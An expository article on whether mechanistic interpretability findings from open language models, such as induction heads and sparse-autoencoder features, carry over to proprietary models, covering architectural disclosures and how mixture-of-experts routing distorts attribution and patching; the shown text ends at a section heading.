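# Architectural differences between open and proprietary language models, and whether interpretability findings carry over

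## What would it mean for a mechanism to carry over between models?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, using billions of weights set by training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network arrives at its predictions by examining its weights and its intermediate values, called activations, as well as its outputs. Researchers outside the companies that build the models can do this only with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They can send prompts to a proprietary model and read its answers, but its weights and activations stay on the company's servers.

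Most published findings come from open models, often small ones, and proprietary models may differ from them in architecture, meaning the kinds of layers a network has and the order in which they run. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote that the vast majority of the field's work has focused on three model families: convolutional image networks, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. They considered it unsettled whether methods built for one architecture work on another, and whether conclusions carry over.

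### The parts of a dense transformer

GPT-style models are transformers. In a dense transformer, every token (a word or a piece of one) passes through all the weights of every layer. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and this becomes the initial value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in.

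A layer has two parts. The first, softmax attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head scores position t against an earlier position s by multiplying the query at t with the key at s, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

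weight(t, s) = softmax over s of [ query(t) · key(s) / √d ]

where d is the length of the key vector. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and writes the sum, through an output matrix, into the stream at position t.

The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector up into a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result back down. The entries of the wide vector are the neurons. Writing r(l) for the residual stream at layer l, the whole layer comes to

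r(l+1) = r(l) + attention + feed-forward

with the feed-forward part reading the stream after attention has written to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the first token vectors plus everything that earlier heads and feed-forward layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this view central because it lets a researcher split a prediction into contributions from single components. The split is slightly idealized because real models also rescale the stream before each component reads it. The scale depends on the input, so the contributions add up cleanly only for one input at a time. Many newer designs keep the stream but change the components that write to it, for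 instance by replacing the feed-forward layer with a mixture-of-experts layer.

### Features and the tools that find them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the activations. The simplest case would be a neuron that responds only to the word "blue", where increasing its activation pushes the output toward blue things. Such monosemantic neurons exist, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

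The usual explanation is superposition. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a clear instance in the image network InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and causes little interference as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The residual stream seems to be under severe pressure to share dimensions in this way. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

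Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to undo superposition. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Given the activation on "bank" in a sentence about a boat, it might return a large value for a "river" entry, a small value for a "place to land" entry, and zero for thousands of others. The dictionary is specific to the model that supplied the activations. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, points out that the SAE features of two models have no built-in correspondence, so researchers have to match them afterwards before claiming that both models contain the same feature.

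A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from a model's activations, such as whether a token of Python code is inside a loop. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in readable form, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Suppose a model reads the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, which pairs letters with numbers, and correctly continues with 3. The experimenter replaces the first C with another letter, and the probability of 3 drops sharply. The experimenter then runs the altered sequence again, but at one chosen layer and position pastes in the activation recorded from the original run. If the model predicts 3 again, that activation carried the missing information.

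### The induction head

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. The best-studied circuit in language models does a simple kind of copying. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit predicts B.

Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley". A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from each token to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, so the position after "Mrs" now carries the information "preceded by Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the second head, the induction head, produces a query that matches keys containing that information. It therefore attends to the first token of "Dursley" and raises that token's logit. Olsson, Elhage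 and colleagues (2022) also show the characteristic error in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Once induction heads have formed, models do worse on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" because they predict "Dursley" again.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" formally defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, without specifying the wiring that produces it. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Across the 34 transformers studied, such heads appear abruptly, in larger models after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Models become much better at using earlier context during the same period. Deleting the heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of that ability. The evidence for the full-scale models, which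 have up to 13 billion parameters, is correlational because the study didn't include deletion experiments on them.

### Four things that can carry over

"Induction heads exist in other models" can mean at least four things: the method for finding them works elsewhere, the same features are present, the mechanism (the algorithm) is the same, or the parts that carry it out are in the same location. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes finer distinctions that also cover when in training a component forms and how it connects to others. He requires two circuits to have at least the same function before calling them the same.

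The random-token test works well across small transformers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) applied it to eight open models and found top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. Deleting the top-scoring head clearly impaired copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may do the same job as the deleted one, so the weak effect in GPT-2 doesn't show that its induction heads are unused. Still, a high score in a new model doesn't replace a causal test. Recurrent layers, which compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, have no softmax attention pattern to score, although patching still works on them.

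Two training runs may store the same feature, such as "preceded by Mrs", along different directions. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave a model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the directions to agree. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that runs from different random starting weights learn the same features up to such a rotation. If so, tools that work on activations, such as probes and SAEs, should transfer once someone has found the rotation, and tools that work directly on weights should transfer less well. The supporting experiments go no further than a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, a very small open model.

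The mechanism can change while the behavior stays the same. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 includes but many other transformers don't.

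Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found a larger divergence. They trained small models of seven designs on the letter-and-number task above and patched each one between its first and second layers. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models of four designs. Mamba and DeltaNet are recurrent. Based alternates a recurrent layer with a short convolution, an operation that mixes each token with the few just before it.

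| Design | Intact input | First letter corrupted | Restored at its number | Restored at the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The attention model runs the induction algorithm in two steps. The first layer attaches the letter to its number, and the second layer looks the pair up. In Mamba, the answer has already reached the final letter after one layer. Arora and colleagues looked inside that layer and found that Mamba also has short convolutions, which link the letter to its number, and that the recurrent state only does the retrieval. Judged by accuracy alone, Mamba's solution would have looked like a slightly weaker version of the attention model's. Whether it counts as induction depends on how much of the internal mechanism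 the term is meant to cover.

Location is the least likely of the four to carry over. Trott tracked previous-token heads during the training of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models released for this kind of research, with nine runs per size. Runs of the same size shared a design and data but started from different random weights. The heads appeared after about two billion tokens in all the runs, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports similar variation in the location of heads that help resolve ambiguous words.

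A design change can move copying out of the attention heads and into another component. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with an extra output component built for copying. These models copy better than ordinary ones, but they show only 4 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. A researcher who relied on the number of induction heads would wrongly conclude that copying had declined.

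A difference in components is therefore poor evidence of a difference in algorithm. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked a circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence and found that its algorithm stayed stable while individual components changed. The components found also depend on the test inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for one task under five input conditions. The connections specific to one condition achieved nothing by themselves. The connections shared by all five circuits kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. This drop is a reason for care with larger models, where a circuit found on one set of prompts may leave out much of what the task needs.

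### The universality hypothesis

Researchers have long disagreed about how much transfer to expect. *Zoom In* gave the optimistic view its standard wording: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, it reported that four different image networks had detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, but it called this evidence anecdotal. It also said that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features for all models. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. In that case, outsiders would learn very little about proprietary models by studying open ones.

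Later evidence for convergence is broad but mostly indirect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings that models learn similar representations despite different random starting weights, widths and architectures, and that similarities appear even between vision and language models. Models with similar representations can still use different mechanisms. *Zoom In* had already pointed out that a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will respond to many of the same pictures.

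The opposite expectation is that systems differ in systematic ways. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that brains and artificial networks share some representations, but that the differences between perceptual systems contradict any strong form of universality. Within machine learning, the best-known counterexample to universality is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on identical data learned entirely different circuits for it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this, deriving equations according to which all the architectures it examines arrange their activations on the same class of geometric shapes. The two modular addition studies cover much the same networks, so at least part of their disagreement is about how coarse a description can be before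 calling two circuits "the same" becomes meaningless.

Wilam's comparison separates which concepts get their own neurons from where in the model the signal for them is clearest. He studied two open code models of similar size, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, using 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. Largely the same concepts had their own neurons in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.67. But for both languages, the signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. His measure, a count of neurons above a threshold, is crude, but unlike SAE features it is defined identically for both models. On this evidence, a list of concepts from one model is a fair first guess for another, but a layer number isn't.

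### Why two released models cannot settle it

Wilam does not attribute the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek to their designs, because the two also differ in training text, the course of training and random starting weights, and a comparison of two models cannot separate the effects of these differences. The problem is general, because any two models from different companies are likely to differ in all three of the things by which Trott defines a model instance: architecture, initial weights and data. They usually differ in size as well. Released models are also not a representative sample of possible models, since most exist for commercial or specific research reasons.

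A controlled comparison changes one thing. Olsson and colleagues ran one that still serves as a model. Their account of induction heads implies that a one-layer transformer cannot have them, because the key at each position has to contain information about the token before it, and that normally takes an earlier layer. So they altered the keys:

new key(j) = a · key(j) + (1 − a) · key(j−1)

with a mixing weight a, between zero and one, that each head learns for itself. For every altered model they trained an ordinary twin in exactly the same way. The altered one-layer model showed the sudden jump in context use and its twin didn't; with two layers, both showed it, the altered model sooner. Here the design has to be the cause, because nothing else differed.

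Few comparisons are that clean, and researchers must choose what to match. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares two models with a billion parameters each, trained on the same 60 billion tokens. One is a plain transformer, and the other restricts half its attention layers to a local window. The second needed about 16% less computation. Matching the two on computation instead would let the second train on more text, and neither choice is neutral. Training settings also matter, since a learning rate that suits one design can work very badly for another. Arora and colleagues trained around 200 models per experiment to tune each design separately.

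Repeated training runs are just as necessary. If previous-token heads form in layer 3 in one run and layer 4 in another run of the same design, then a one-layer shift between two designs, each trained once, can't be attributed to the difference in design. Finally, the test has to measure the same thing in every model. That favors patching, which measures how replacing activations affects the output, over scores that presuppose a particular kind of head.

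At larger sizes, researchers mostly have to compare models that are only closely matched. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) uses one of the better pairs, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. Both are released models trained with recipes from the same family, but Olmo 3 uses only attention, while Olmo Hybrid also has recurrent layers. The strictest controls exist only for models far smaller than any proprietary system. Olsson and colleagues consider their own altered-key experiment weak evidence about large models, where induction may be only one of several mechanisms that form during the same period of training.

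## How do proprietary models differ in design from the open ones researchers study?

How far results from open models apply to a proprietary one depends partly on its architecture, which only the developer can confirm. Google has disclosed the general architecture type of some Gemini models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published almost nothing about the layers of their current models. The features Google has disclosed also appear in recent open models. Much of the difference is therefore between the older, mostly small open models studied in most interpretability papers and the large models of 2025 and 2026, whether open or proprietary.

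### What the developers disclose

Developers usually release a model with a model card or system card, which describes the model and its testing. The clearest about a proprietary architecture is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which describes a sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer. The feed-forward layers of an MoE model consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A developer can therefore add weights without adding as much computation per token. Google also calls the model natively multimodal, meaning that it learned from other media together with text. It accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video at a time and produces text.

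Very different networks would fit this description, because Google does not give the number of experts, the number each token uses, the total size or the type of attention. A "transformer-based" model could also include layers that look only at nearby tokens, and arguably some recurrent layers. Google credits "developments to the model architecture" for part of the improvement over earlier Gemini models, but does not name them. Gemini 2.5 was already a natively multimodal sparse MoE transformer, so the changes are in details these labels don't cover.

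Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a successor on October 13, 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a separate card for it. A third-party table (AI Toolbox, 2026) gives another model of that generation, Gemini 4 Carbon, a context limit of 1,048,576 tokens, in line with Gemini 3 Pro's. A reasonable guess is that the broad type of architecture has carried over too, but the finer details may have changed, since Google changed them between the two previous generations.

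OpenAI discloses less. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company filters data and uses reinforcement learning to make the model reason before answering, but it doesn't give the layer type, parameter count or number of experts. The fullest account of the model's training data is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form prepared for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI ticked the highest bracket for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

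Those numbers are of limited use because the brackets have no upper limit, and an open model, Llama 3, had already passed 10 trillion training tokens in 2024. They also don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is natively multimodal. OpenAI calls it "a text-output model with multimodal understanding capabilities", but also writes that the audiovisual material entered training through captions, transcripts, metadata or related text, so a million hours of video may have reached the network largely as words. The form also has no entry for whether images were part of training from the start or were added later.

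Third parties fill some of the gaps, with varying reliability. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gupta, 2026) lists a context of 1,050,000 tokens, which any paying customer could check, but parameter counts are much harder to verify. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, gives figures it labels as rumored for the earlier GPT-5.5: about 1.8 trillion parameters, with about 110 billion used per token. It also says that every model rumored to power a leading closed service is an MoE model, except Claude. Such rumors may be right, but they can't support a claim about which interpretability findings apply.

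Even the broad architectural type of Anthropic's models is unknown. A DeepLearning.AI news article, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, lists both models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, mentions that the current model reads images and PDFs, but several designs could provide that capability.

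Anthropic states in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. With Fable 5.2, the safeguards send many queries in these fields to less capable models. Product names therefore don't match networks one to one. Someone who runs an open model themselves knows which network produced each output, while a customer of a proprietary service often has to rely on the developer for that information.

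### Two generations of open models

The table compares Gemini 3 Pro with two groups of open models. Interpretability researchers have used the first four heavily, partly because they are easy to run and tools for them, such as trained sparse autoencoders, already exist. The next eight are among the stronger open models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have no row because the columns for experts and attention would be empty.

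"Full" attention means softmax attention over all earlier tokens. A window restricts a layer's attention to the most recent tokens. A shared expert processes every token, in addition to the experts the router selects for that token.

| Model | Experts used per token | Attention | Context in tokens | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Dense | Full | 1,024 | Text |
| Pythia (2023) | Dense | Full | 2,048 | Text |
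| Llama 3 (2024) | Dense | Full | 8K; 128K from version 3.1 | Text |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Dense | Alternates a 4,096-token window with full | 8K | Text |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 1 of 128, plus 1 shared | Blocks of 8,192 tokens in three layers of four, full in the fourth | 1M | Text, images |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | A learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens | 128K | Text |
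| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 8 of 128 | Full | 32K, extendable to 128K | Text |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 8 of 384, plus 1 shared | Full | 128K | Text |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4 of 128 | Alternates a 128-token window with full | 128K | Text |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 10 of 512, plus 1 shared | Three recurrent layers to one full | 256K, extendable to 1M | Text, images, video |
| Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared | 1,024-token window in 25 layers, full in 5 | 256K | Text, images, video frames |
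| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Dense | 1,024-token window and full, 5 to 1 | 256K | Text, images, video frames |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025, proprietary) | MoE, numbers undisclosed | Undisclosed | Up to 1M | Text, images, audio, video |

Anyone can check the design entries for the open models against the configuration files that come with the weights, but the only evidence for Gemini 3 Pro's entries is Google's statements.

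Context length, the longest input a model accepts, is less informative than the other design facts because it is a poor guide to how well the model uses long inputs. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 includes a test of retrieving one of several similar items from a text of 128,000 tokens. The dense 31B model scored 66.4%, the MoE model 44.1%, and the smallest model in the family 19.1%, although all three accept inputs of that length. Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation, scored 13.5%.

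### Is the divide really between open and proprietary?

On every feature Google has disclosed, Gemini 3 Pro resembles the open models of 2025 and 2026 more than GPT-2 or Pythia does, so the models in the table don't divide by openness. Seven of the eight recent open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Llama 4 Maverick combines this design with a million-token context and native training on text and images, which covers most of the published description of Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3.5 has nearly the same combination, plus recurrent layers. Researchers can therefore use open models to test whether a finding from Pythia survives any one of these changes.

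A model's age is only a rough guide to its design, though. Gemma 2 already limited attention to a local window in half its layers in 2024, and GPT-3's 2020 paper describes alternating full attention with a local pattern. Size isn't a reliable guide either, since the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and is dense.

Developers still release dense models. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the dense Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% and the MoE version 82.6%, and the dense model is also ahead in coding and science. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, attributes the MoE version's practical appeal to its lower computation, since it uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. He also notes that the two models have the same ratio of windowed to full attention layers. This makes them a useful pair for studying experts, but the dense model has 60 layers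 and the MoE model 30, so a difference between the two could come from depth.

The recent open models also differ a great deal from each other. Routing sparsity, the share of available experts that a token uses, is about 6% in Qwen3-235B and Gemma 4 26B, 3% in gpt-oss-120b, 2% in Qwen3.5 and under 1% in Llama 4 Maverick, excluding shared experts. Some use full attention in every layer, and others are mostly recurrent. No single design can therefore replace GPT-2 as the standard object of study, and a finding that holds in gpt-oss-120b still needs testing in Qwen3.5. A finding that holds in several of these models is better evidence about Gemini 3 Pro than a result from the one that looks most similar, because nobody outside Google knows which one is most similar.

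### What Gemma and gpt-oss reveal about their makers

Google and OpenAI both build open models alongside their proprietary ones. There is some basis for treating Google's open Gemma models as smaller copies of its proprietary Gemini models. ApX, a site that collects model specifications, describes Gemma 4 as built from Gemini 3 research and technology, and Wang's *Gemma 4 Explained* traces the first Gemma models of 2024 to Gemini architecture research. Gemma 4 also resembles Gemini 3 Pro in design. Both are natively multimodal, and Gemma 4 has an MoE version.

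Gemini and Gemma have not always shared a design, despite their shared research. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 was a sparse MoE model while the Gemma 3 models were dense, so anyone who inferred the design of Gemini's feed-forward layers from Gemma's would have been wrong about a basic property. The two families also serve different purposes. Google designed the smaller Gemma 4 models for phones and laptops, where memory is scarce, and some of their features make sense mainly because of that limit.

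The evidence from gpt-oss is weaker, and it supports only tentative guesses about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, and they process only text. They show that OpenAI knew how to build MoE models by then. They also alternate windowed and full attention, much as GPT-3 did, which makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI's undisclosed models in between used a similar pattern. But a company may well choose a different design for a model that other people will run on their own hardware, and it has a commercial reason not to publish its best ideas. Anthropic has no comparable family of open models, so there is no similar evidence about Claude.

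### What has no open counterpart

Researchers can't choose an open stand-in for a feature that the developer hasn't disclosed. Gemma 4 has several features that a description as brief as Gemini 3 Pro's would leave out, and some of them matter for interpretability. In its two smallest models, for example, every layer has its own small table of token embeddings, so token information enters the residual stream at every layer, not only at the bottom. A researcher who splits a prediction into contributions has to count these embeddings as an additional source.

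In another example, the full-attention layers of Gemma 4 use unified keys and values to save memory. Standard analyses treat where a head attends (keys) and what it copies (values) separately, but merging the two vectors links them. Proprietary models may contain changes this large or larger that outsiders don't know about.

The open models in the table also lack some combinations of features. None combines audio input, MoE layers and a million-token context, as Gemini 3 Pro does. In the Gemma 4 family, the three sizes that accept audio are all dense, and the MoE model takes only text and images. Researchers can study each feature in a model that has it, but this misses interactions between features. For example, if experts in a multimodal model specialize by medium, experiments on a text-only MoE model would not reveal it.

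Scale does not clearly separate proprietary models from open ones. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained that model on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), which no academic group could match. But the open DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Digital Applied, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its total parameter count is close to the rumored size of GPT-5.5, though GPT-6 Astra may be larger.

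The tighter constraint is the memory and computing power that experiments need. Google notes in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that the model's weights, at 16 bits each, fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the same precision, 1.6 trillion weights take up 3.2 terabytes, enough to fill 40 such GPUs before any activations are stored. Using few experts per token doesn't reduce this, because all of them have to be in memory in case the router picks them. Activation patching also needs many runs per prompt, and training sparse autoencoders needs activations from millions or billions of tokens. Most experiments on MoE and hybrid designs therefore use models far smaller than the largest ones available for download.

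## How does expert routing change what interpretability methods measure?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward weights that process a token depend on the token itself. Researchers developed patching and attribution on dense models, where a slightly different input gives a slightly different output. Routing breaks that assumption because a small change in the input can send the token to a different expert.

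### From router scores to a weighted sum

Like a dense feed-forward layer, an MoE layer reads the residual stream vector x at one position and adds a result back. The router holds one learned vector per expert and takes its dot product with x, which gives each expert i a score sᵢ. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and a softmax turns those k scores into weights gᵢ. Each selected expert Eᵢ then processes x, and the layer adds up the results in those proportions:

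y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the k selected experts

The other experts don't run at all.

The design of expert layers varies between models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 passes each expert's score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between zero and one, and then divides the selected values by their sum. It also has a shared expert, which is easier to interpret than the routed experts because it runs on every token and so behaves like a small dense feed-forward network. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design without shared experts, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no measurable gain in quality from adding one to a smaller Qwen3-style model.

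Researchers ran several of the routing experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B. DeepSeek-V3 is more than twenty times larger. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the exact size of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Layers | 61, the first three dense | 48, all MoE |
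| Routed experts per MoE layer | 256 | 128 |
| Routed experts per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per MoE layer | 1 | None |
| Load balancing | Bias adjustment, plus a very weak auxiliary loss | Auxiliary loss |

There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128, so two tokens may share few or none of their feed-forward weights in a given layer.

### Load balancing

Without a correction, a router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, and the rest get too little training to be useful. The traditional correction is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error:

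penalty = α · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, scaled so that an even split gives 1. Pᵢ is the expert's average router score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Raising α evens out the load but moves the weights away from the values that would predict text best.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the alternative that DeepSeek-V3 later adopted. Each expert gets a bias bᵢ, and the layer selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training batch, the algorithm lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by a small fixed step. In a test with 3-billion-parameter models, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 52% more tokens than an even share under the auxiliary loss and 4% more under bias adjustment. Perplexity, a measure of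 prediction error, also fell slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92.

The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weight gᵢ still comes from the original score. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore select an expert with a lower original score than one it leaves out. A researcher who reconstructs the selection from the original scores will identify the wrong experts for some tokens. Both methods also push the router to spread tokens across experts, so how often an expert runs partly reflects the balancing and not only what the expert is good for.

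### A slight change that swaps an expert

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses top-2 routing. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number, the amount it adds to the logit for "Paris". A small change to the input shifts two of the router scores by 0.02 each.

| Expert | Output | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| C | −4 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
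| D | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Before the change, the layer selects experts A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so its output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 4 = 1.81. After the change, C replaces B with the same weight, and the output falls to 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.35. If all four experts ran, weighted by a softmax over all four scores, the output would only fall from 0.58 to 0.54.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. Top-k selection divides the input space into regions, one for each set of k experts. The layer's output changes smoothly within a region and jumps at the boundaries, where a selected and an unselected expert have equal scores. A token's distance from a boundary depends on its routing margin, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*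 (2026) defines as the k-th highest score minus the next one. The margin in the example is 0.02, and with a margin of 1, the same change to the input would have had almost no effect.

Many interpretability methods approximate the model linearly by measuring the slope of the output at the current input and extrapolating. In the example, the slope predicts an output of 1.80 after the change, but the true value is −0.35. The slope contains no information about C because, as *ProbMoE* (2026) explains, gradients reach the router only through the weights of the selected experts.

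Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, is meant to do better by adding up slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one. For a smooth function, the resulting scores sum to the total change in the output. In the example, the slopes along a path across the boundary sum to about −0.02, while the output falls by 2.17. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports this failure in a real model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The scores left a large part of the output change unexplained when the model recomputed its routing along the path, and holding the routing fixed reduced the error substantially. However, scores computed with fixed routing only explain how the selected experts used the input, not how the input affected which experts ran.

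Patching does not use slopes, so it measures the jump correctly, but the result is harder to interpret. In a dense model, a patched activation passes through the same later weights as the original one. In an MoE model, it can also change which experts are selected in every later layer, so the measured effect mixes the information in the activation with the effect of running different experts. "Removing expert B" is also ambiguous. If B's weight goes unused, the example's output is 0.73; if A takes over the full weight, it is 1.00; and if the router replaces B with C, it is −0.33. A paper that reports the effect of removing an expert has to specify which of these methods it used.

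### How often do experts swap in practice?

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often small rounding differences change which experts a model uses. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text in two software systems, one built for generating text and one for training, which do the same mathematics but round numbers differently. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

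Most of these swaps have little effect. The KL divergence between the two systems' predictions was about 0.0015 for the MoE model, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues recorded the expert choices in one system and replayed them in the other, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so the swaps account for most of the gap between the two models. The average effect is small partly because a swap at the boundary involves the lowest-weighted selected expert, and with eight experts that weight is at most one eighth. The four-expert example therefore shows a larger effect than is typical. But tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model, so a minority of swaps have a large effect. An earlier paper, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), also found that changes in routing usually reduce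 trained models' accuracy only slightly.

Interpretability experiments disturb a model far more than rounding does. When Lu, Modarressi and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, Mixtral selected a different pair of experts in 70 of 128 cases at the one layer they examined closely.

One response is to hold the routing fixed, as Nguyen did for attribution. Developers do the same in reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that routing undermines a first-order approximation that training relies on, and that replaying the selected experts restores the approximation.

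The other approach is to change only the routing. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) does this by adding a bias to the router scores, which switches the experts in a layer without changing the vector they receive there. *RouteVerify* (2026) swapped the routing in all layers at once in nine model checkpoints that were judging steps of reasoning, and found larger effects than random swaps produced. In six of the nine, replacing the residual stream at one place had more effect than swapping the routing across the whole reasoning step. But the routing swap had the larger effect in three checkpoints, including gpt-oss-120b, near the point where two reasoning texts first diverged. Expert selection thus carries some of the computation, and patching only the residual stream can't separate out that part.

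### Tracing a fact to an expert

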